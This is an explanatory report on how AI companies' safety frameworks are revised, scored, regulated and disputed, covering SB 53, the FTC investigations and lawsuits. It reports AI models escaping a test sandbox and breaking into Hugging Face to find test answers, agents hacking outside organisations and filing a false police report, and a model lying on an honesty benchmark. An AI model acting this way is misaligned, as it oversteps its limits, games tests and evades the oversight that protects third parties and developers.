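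On the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies omitted good and bad news about equally often, but they were vaguer about the bad news, mentioning the subject of a change without admitting that the rule had become weaker. Google DeepMind, for instance, once defined a danger threshold partly by AI progress speeding up to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple, yet the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" such definitions. The evidence of decoupling is therefore weaker than the strict figures suggest, because a writer proud of the new material might describe the rest loosely without meaning to hide anything.

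### Using a language model to do the reading

A system built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 commitments, quoting the old and new text and giving a reason for each decision. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the remaining 466 after a spot check of 45 turned up one error. When the same model repeated the task three times, at least one run differed from Zhu's coding on 249 commitments. Zhu reread these against the documents, had fresh copies of the model code them without access to the earlier answers, and resolved the remaining differences.

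This second review lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Most corrections changed "silent" to "partially announced". The lenient rate depends heavily on how a reader treats a vague mention, so another careful reader might change it again.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu almost completely on which changes were material. On whether the company had announced a change, their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, the same distinction that produces the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. On this sample, the two models' coding gave strict rates of 52%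 and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the headline figure may be a few points too high.

No human apart from Zhu coded the documents independently, which Zhu calls the study's most serious limitation. Every model used came from Anthropic, whose framework accounts for two of the eight revisions in the table. A human reader or another company's model would be a better check than more runs of Claude, and Zhu has released the material needed for such a check. Zhu also cannot say whether 64% is high, because nobody has measured the same thing for other regulated documents. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) begins similar work on internet platforms' terms and policies, which may eventually provide a comparison.

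### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, relies on expert judgment instead of fixed scoring rules to grade AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using company documents, safety tests of released models, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades and published some of the experts' comments, but kept individual grades confidential.

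Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, listed as a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

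The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Zhu's records include some of the wording, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the panel. Meta's rule for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. The panel's views are useful for judging how much damage such changes do, which is a matter of opinion.

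Critics focus mainly on those views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, announced the results by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". According to the institute's biographies, one panel member, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, which may rule out financial ties to the companies but does not make the panel neutral about the danger.

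Some of the headings also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies can earn credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might disagree with that statement. Because the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are secret, outsiders can't tell how much endorsing it affected a company's grade.

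Under another heading, the institute assesses whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and it faults Mistral's leaders for playing the danger down. Such an acknowledgment therefore earns a company credit from some of its strongest critics, but the companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement still received a C+ at best.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights, because their customers, not the developers, decide which safety controls to add. This objection is reasonable for some of the headings, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework more than a year after its promised one was due.

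### The same companies under four measures

The studies can rate one company very differently. In the table, Zhu's figure is for each company's largest revision with a published account.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises with public evidence | Stelling and colleagues: content of framework | Zhu: changes silent on the strict standard | Future of Life Institute: score out of 4.3 |
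|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 57% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 60% or more | 34% | 67% | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 60% or more (Google) | 20% | 75% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 60% or more | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 60% or more | 18% | 86% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | No account published | 0.65 |

OpenAI's 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave full credit for adequate public evidence on fairly loose promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared a document with what they would expect of a nuclear operator. Zhu's figures don't measure how good a framework is. A company that removed all its safeguards but announced every change openly would have a silent revision rate of zero.

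OpenAI and Anthropic do well on three of the four measures, which makes it less likely that the Future of Life Institute's ranking merely reflects its politics. A campaigning panel might give every company lower marks without changing the order much. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute took its headings for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare that part of the index.

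None of these studies observes what happens inside a company. The institute comes closest, since it considers how released models behave and what harm they may have done, but it says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true. A developer that ran its promised tests carelessly, or overruled the employees who ran them, could do well on all four measures. It could also improve each result without making any model safer, by publishing more documents, writing a fuller framework, marking up its edits or filling in the questionnaire.

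### Whether scores change what companies do

There is little evidence that scores change companies' conduct. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's questionnaire is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half the companies now complete it, after showing little interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious reason to think well of the project, and answering a questionnaire is a modest change in conduct. xAI, which had answered in every earlier round, did not answer in 2026.

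Meta seems a better example of scoring influencing a company, but other explanations are possible. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a new framework with 57 additional commitments. Companies were updating their frameworks at that time as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, and the institute had also changed its methods slightly, adding two headings and one expert. The retreats on pausing that the panel criticised all came after the institute published its first index in November 2024, so scoring did not prevent them, although the companies might have gone further if nobody had been watching.

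A more revealing test would look at individual criticisms. SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores and suggesting improvements to each framework. If its ratings influence companies, later versions of the frameworks should fix the faults it identified more often than comparable faults it missed. A record like Zhu's would show which passages changed. Even then, SaferAI could not attribute every improvement to its ratings, because some of its criteria resemble provisions in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and a company might make the same change to satisfy a regulator.

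## When promises and warnings acquire legal force

Groups that score safety frameworks can embarrass a company but cannot make it follow its own rules. In California, SB 53 turned these voluntary frameworks into a legal duty for large AI developers, and the Attorney General can now sue a developer that breaks its own. Plaintiffs also quote executives' warnings in court as evidence that the technology is dangerous, while securities lawyers put similar warnings into share offerings to protect the company.

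### A duty to follow one's own rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The statute doesn't specify what the danger thresholds or safeguards must be.

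A framework must address dangers much smaller than extinction. The Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The death of a single user, such as Adam Raine, falls outside this definition.

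A company may change its framework at any time. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", but the statute does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The statute also does not require a list of changes, so a company could justify a new version in general terms and leave readers to find the weakened rules themselves, as they had to with many of the revisions Zhu studied. A company could also loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, watchdogs would be checking its conduct against a text it had abandoned. It is unclear whether a court would accept the unpublished version as the one that bound the company.

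SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and it forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The ban on misleading statements about risk also covers what a developer says outside its framework. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that, after Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, a company spokesman said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to put that commitment in its framework, but a large developer that announced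 such a pause and secretly kept training would probably be breaking the law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the duty covers. The cap does not rise with the amount a company would lose by keeping its word. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so the Attorney General might seek several penalties over one release. An official finding could hurt a company more than the fine, since the company could not dismiss it as a critic's opinion. Outsiders who suspect a violation, as The Midas Project does in OpenAI's case, have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

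The evidence for such a case is mostly inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. These provisions would not cover an employee who mailed files to a professor, as "Mr. Butts" did. The state's public-records law does not apply to the reports, so a watchdog benefits only if the Attorney General acts on the information.

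The bill once required independent audits from 2030, which would have provided another source of evidence, but its supporters dropped them to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Outside auditors had no discernible effect on chemical plants' emissions, but they checked only management systems. An auditor of an AI company could check whether it had run the tests it promised, which outsiders usually cannot determine.

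### Anthropic's two policies

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Critics allege that the law had a perverse effect, because Anthropic gave the state a thinner document and kept its fuller promises in the voluntary policy, where nobody could enforce them.

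Anthropic said the voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law. This is a reasonable defence, because a company that risked a fine for every unmet aspiration would soon publish fewer of them. But the arrangement also lets a company take credit for the stronger document while being legally accountable only for the weaker one.

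The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was part of its voluntary policy. Had it been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would still have allowed the withdrawal but would have required Anthropic to justify it. Breaking the voluntary policy does not in itself violate the law, but misleading the public about it could, because the rule on false statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document describes it. A watchdog therefore has to check which document contains a promise before calling a breach illegal.

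### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach but requires faster incident reporting and sets higher penalties for repeated violations. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to show that they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

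| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
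| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate. California's Attorney General can fault a company for an incomplete framework or for breaking it, but not for promising too little. However, watchdogs can see more of what companies disclose under California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers must publish their transparency reports there, whereas similar European disclosures go directly to regulators.

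### What SB 53 missed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed its part, though California's SB 53 did not require it to tell even the state.

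The statute requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition depends on severe harm. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody reported an injury at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

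KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the part of the definition about deception, and only to tests meant to bring out that deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the incident was arguably reportable if the models deceived the company while getting out. OpenAI's account describes them exploiting a flaw, which is not obviously deception, so KQED is probably right that the company had no duty to report.

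The public would not have learned much from mandatory reports anyway, because developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised and combined information, starting in 2027. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether they have had any.

The Attorney General's other possible case would rest on OpenAI's framework, which has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. OpenAI would be in violation if it had promised a particular kind of isolation for its tests and failed to provide it, but without such a promise, the escape alone would not be a violation. A company that writes its own rules cannot be held to one it did not think to include, and catastrophic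 risks are likely to include some it did not foresee. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but does not think the work is finished.

Other authorities have responded to this and later incidents. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and remedy them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Such requests gather facts and are not formal proceedings. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty may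 be that it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against promises made outside safety frameworks. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct in any industry. On 30 September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer. The day before the confirmation, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

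A company acts deceptively if it makes a material claim, or omits something material, in a way likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* takes this standard from the FTC's July 2026 draft policy on AI systems that companies secretly steer towards ideological ends. In the draft, the FTC applies the standard to implied claims as well as explicit ones. The standard could also apply to a company that advertised safety tests but skipped them, and the FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

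Materiality is the harder condition to prove for safety frameworks. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do, and few people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks have read its developer's pause commitment. Materiality would be easier to show for a business that bought access to the model because of the developer's reputation for caution. Advertising that describes a product as safe for children is easier to challenge than any framework.

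A general warning about AI does not correct a specific false statement. A company accused of misleading consumers might use its warnings as a defense, arguing that no reasonable consumer thought its technology harmless after its chief executive had spoken of human extinction. But a consumer who knows that AI may be catastrophic can still be misled about whether the company tested the model it released last week.

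To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test does not depend on what the company has said. Unfairness fits the Hugging Face attack better than deception does, because people whose data is on a hacked server cannot protect themselves by reading an AI company's policies. The agency would still need evidence of substantial consumer injury, and OpenAI could point to the benefits that a great many people get from its products.

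The FTC used both theories against the Wyndham hotel group after hackers stole the payment details of more than 619,000 of the group's customers. The agency alleged that Wyndham had exaggerated its data security and that the weak security was itself unfair. A federal appeals court let the unfairness claim proceed in 2015, and Wyndham settled. The case suggests that poor safeguards can break federal law even if no statute lists the required safeguards.

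On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). They asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source cited by Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. By asking for both marketing and incident records, the agency can compare what the companies said with what they knew. An earlier FTC demand had asked OpenAI for everything it had told the public about the risks and limitations of its products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi reported.

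The FTC can demand a company's internal papers at the start of an investigation, whereas tobacco's critics waited decades for a box of them. The agency can also seek information from watchdogs, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it plans to do so from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's records might show what the companies told it in private, but companies may be less willing to confide in an evaluator if the government can obtain its files.

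The investigation had produced no finding by the end of October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that the broadcasters that confirmed the investigation named no specific conduct under examination. A first violation of Section 5 usually results in an order governing the company's future conduct, with civil penalties if the company disobeys it.

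State governments have moved faster, using OpenAI's own reassurances as evidence against it. Florida sued the company in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. Eight more states sued in October under consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI misled users, including children, by presenting its chatbot as safe.

### Warnings as evidence of danger

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 that relies on AI companies' alarming statements. The plaintiffs want a judge to bar five AI developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

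They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek a court order against business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
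- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as public health.

Californians can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, ruling that a medical association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policies. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count, so the nonprofits will probably have to show that they diverted resources to work other than their lawsuit.

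The companies' warnings are useful to the plaintiffs because courts usually exclude second-hand statements but let a party's own words count against it. Anthropic's share-offering documents clearly qualify, and statements by a serving chief executive probably do. Some of the most famous quotations are weaker evidence. Sam Altman joked about the end of the world before OpenAI existed, and Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" nine years before founding xAI. A judge might well decide that neither man was speaking for the company being sued.

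The warnings are better evidence of what the companies knew than of how great the danger is, and that knowledge can decide a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The court required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. The plaintiffs had to establish this from decades-old records, whereas plaintiffs suing AI companies can quote a securities filing.

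Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs still have to prove the harm. Amodei's 25% estimate does not show that Anthropic's next model is likely to hurt anyone, or that stopping five American companies would prevent a disaster. The plaintiffs therefore begin with past incidents, alleging that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are easier to prove than a risk of extinction, but they might justify only a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests.

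The companies could also argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California courts sometimes decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to settle complex economic policy, and the Legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier development without banning it. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 has a clause saying that compliance with it does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. Bot Mutiny reported that by 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Florida's narrower request, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, was also pending.

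Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on a lawsuit with the opposite complaint, in which plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a joint promise of caution can carry a legal risk that a company acting alone would avoid.

### Warnings as protection

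A warning can also help a company in court. American law has required health warnings on cigarette packets since 1966. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law blocked claims that the companies' advertising after 1969 should have included stronger warnings, but it let smokers pursue claims that the companies had lied or broken an express promise. No comparable federal statute protects AI developers, but someone who used a product after a clear and specific warning will still find it harder to argue that the company concealed the danger.

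Companies usually address formal warnings to investors. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A company's main protection is a detailed list of risks. In 1993, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by investors who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The issuers had stated in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds, but they had also explained at length why it might not. The court held that such warnings must be specific, so a vague remark that all investments carry risk would not have been enough.

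Anthropic depends heavily on this doctrine because the stronger protection Congress gave companies' forecasts in 1995 excludes initial public offerings. Buyers received 93 pages of risk factors, so a buyer whose shares collapse after an AI catastrophe will struggle to show that Anthropic hid the possibility.

Such warnings protect a company less when what they warn of has already happened. Facebook told investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders pursue the claim that this was misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling. After that, a company that warned that its models might gain unauthorised access, without mentioning that they already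 had, would have been taking a serious legal risk. Anthropic's disclosure of four such cases may be candid, but a careful securities lawyer would also have advised it.

The protection applies only to claims by investors. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote the passage about uninsurable losses in Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November. A more specific warning protects Anthropic better from its shareholders, but it is also more useful to people trying to stop the company's work. A shareholder suit is probably the more immediate worry for a company about to sell shares, so its lawyers have good reason to leave the warning in.

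## Cases in which AI companies are said to have broken or rewritten their rules

So far, no court or regulator has publicly ruled that a frontier developer broke its own safety framework. The disputes have taken place in the press and online, between the companies and a few outsiders who read their documents closely. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, started most of these disputes. Two of the five cases below concern OpenAI, and the others concern Google, xAI and Anthropic.

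### Arguments over what a rule means

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical and ties safeguards to the ratings. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing a model, and others guard against misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on LessWrong that month, quotes a passage requiring misalignment safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk associated with a misaligned model circumventing human control".

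In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was this capable. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution. Most of the safeguards the report then describes are against misuse, such as training the model to refuse destructive requests and scanning conversations for signs of an attack.

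Protection against misalignment was weaker. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' coding work inside the company for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate as a safeguard for internal use. In a note near the end of the report, OpenAI explained why it thought this acceptable. It had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

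The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, since one of its earlier, weaker models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before releasing the model.

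Several outside readers sided with the watchdog. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. All three read the text after the dispute had begun, and all had criticized AI companies before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it dates from ten months earlier, when no dispute depended on the interpretation. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the things that a High cybersecurity rating triggers, but adds the word "probably". The critics' reading was therefore the natural one, but the doubt OpenAI raised already existed before the dispute.

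Even on OpenAI's own reading, its decision is hard to defend. When the company could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, it assumed that the model had it. OpenAI admits in the system card that it also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it assumed that the model lacked the ability. According to the same document, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Human experts were involved, so this does not prove that the model could have continued alone, but it does make the company's confidence look premature.

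The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July, some experts again doubted whether the company had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI has since moved towards what its critics wanted, probably more because of the escape than the complaint in February. The company says it now monitors all agentic uses of its newer model Astra for misalignment, including during training and testing, and that its security staff can interrupt risky activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest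 planned training run of one type and was preparing another version of the framework.

The dispute with Google also began that February. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

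The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that the public had therefore used a frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation.

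That suspicion rests on the timing and on the jump in scores, which overstates what the update added, because a mode that reasons for longer would have beaten the ordinary model anyway. But the promise applies to any material increase in performance, whichever model lay underneath, and 84.6% looks like one. Google kept its word, but failed to publish the results, if its additional evaluations were the kind its framework requires rather than a quick check. Only Google knows which they were, and Gallagher mentions no further explanation from the company.

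### Rules that a company seems not to have applied

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. It commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI must give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier determines which safeguards apply.

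OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for these models contained no tiers and no sections on the four dangers. The Midas Project had noticed the gap and accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the law lets the company choose its rules but then requires it to "follow through".

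OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document shows how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its highest rating. The report on Astra made clear that OpenAI did not consider the model harmless.

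This defense works reasonably well for hacking, where readers got an equivalent warning under another name, but not for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to The Midas Project. Outsiders had most reason to want the loss-of-control assessment, because OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment in July.

The evidence is stronger here than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, since anyone can check the safety reports for the tiers. The reports don't include them, but OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, or it may not have assigned any. The Midas Project reads the framework as a promise to publish the tiers, in which case either would be a breach. OpenAI did not say which had happened in its statement to Fortune, though it could easily have done so if the tiers existed.

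xAI made a more precise promise than OpenAI or Google. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and in August it followed with a fuller version, six months after its own deadline. The fuller version set a limit on the MASK benchmark, which tests a model's honesty. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on this test, xAI would not deploy it. A week later, Gallagher writes, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

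xAI argued that the limit did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do, than when it only chats. There is something to be said for xAI's view, since a test of honesty in conversation may reveal little about how a model writes software. But xAI had finished its framework only a week before and must have known that the coding model was coming. It could have written the exemption into the text.

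Schimmelfennig expected such evasions to fail where the standard was clear. The 50% limit was very clear, but xAI released the model anyway. The company may have cared less about its standing with safety researchers than the EU's members did about theirs with one another.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but presumably means the share of lies, since it falls "just below the threshold".) The company may have made the model more honest because of its limit, which would be a modest success for the framework. It may also have adjusted the model until it passed this one test. The score alone cannot distinguish between the two, and a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

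### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

People disagree about whether Anthropic had the right to do what it did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not about what it did. The policy dates from September 2023 and was the first safety framework of any AI company. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a danger threshold needed the safeguards of the next level, and Anthropic would pause if they were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" and ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

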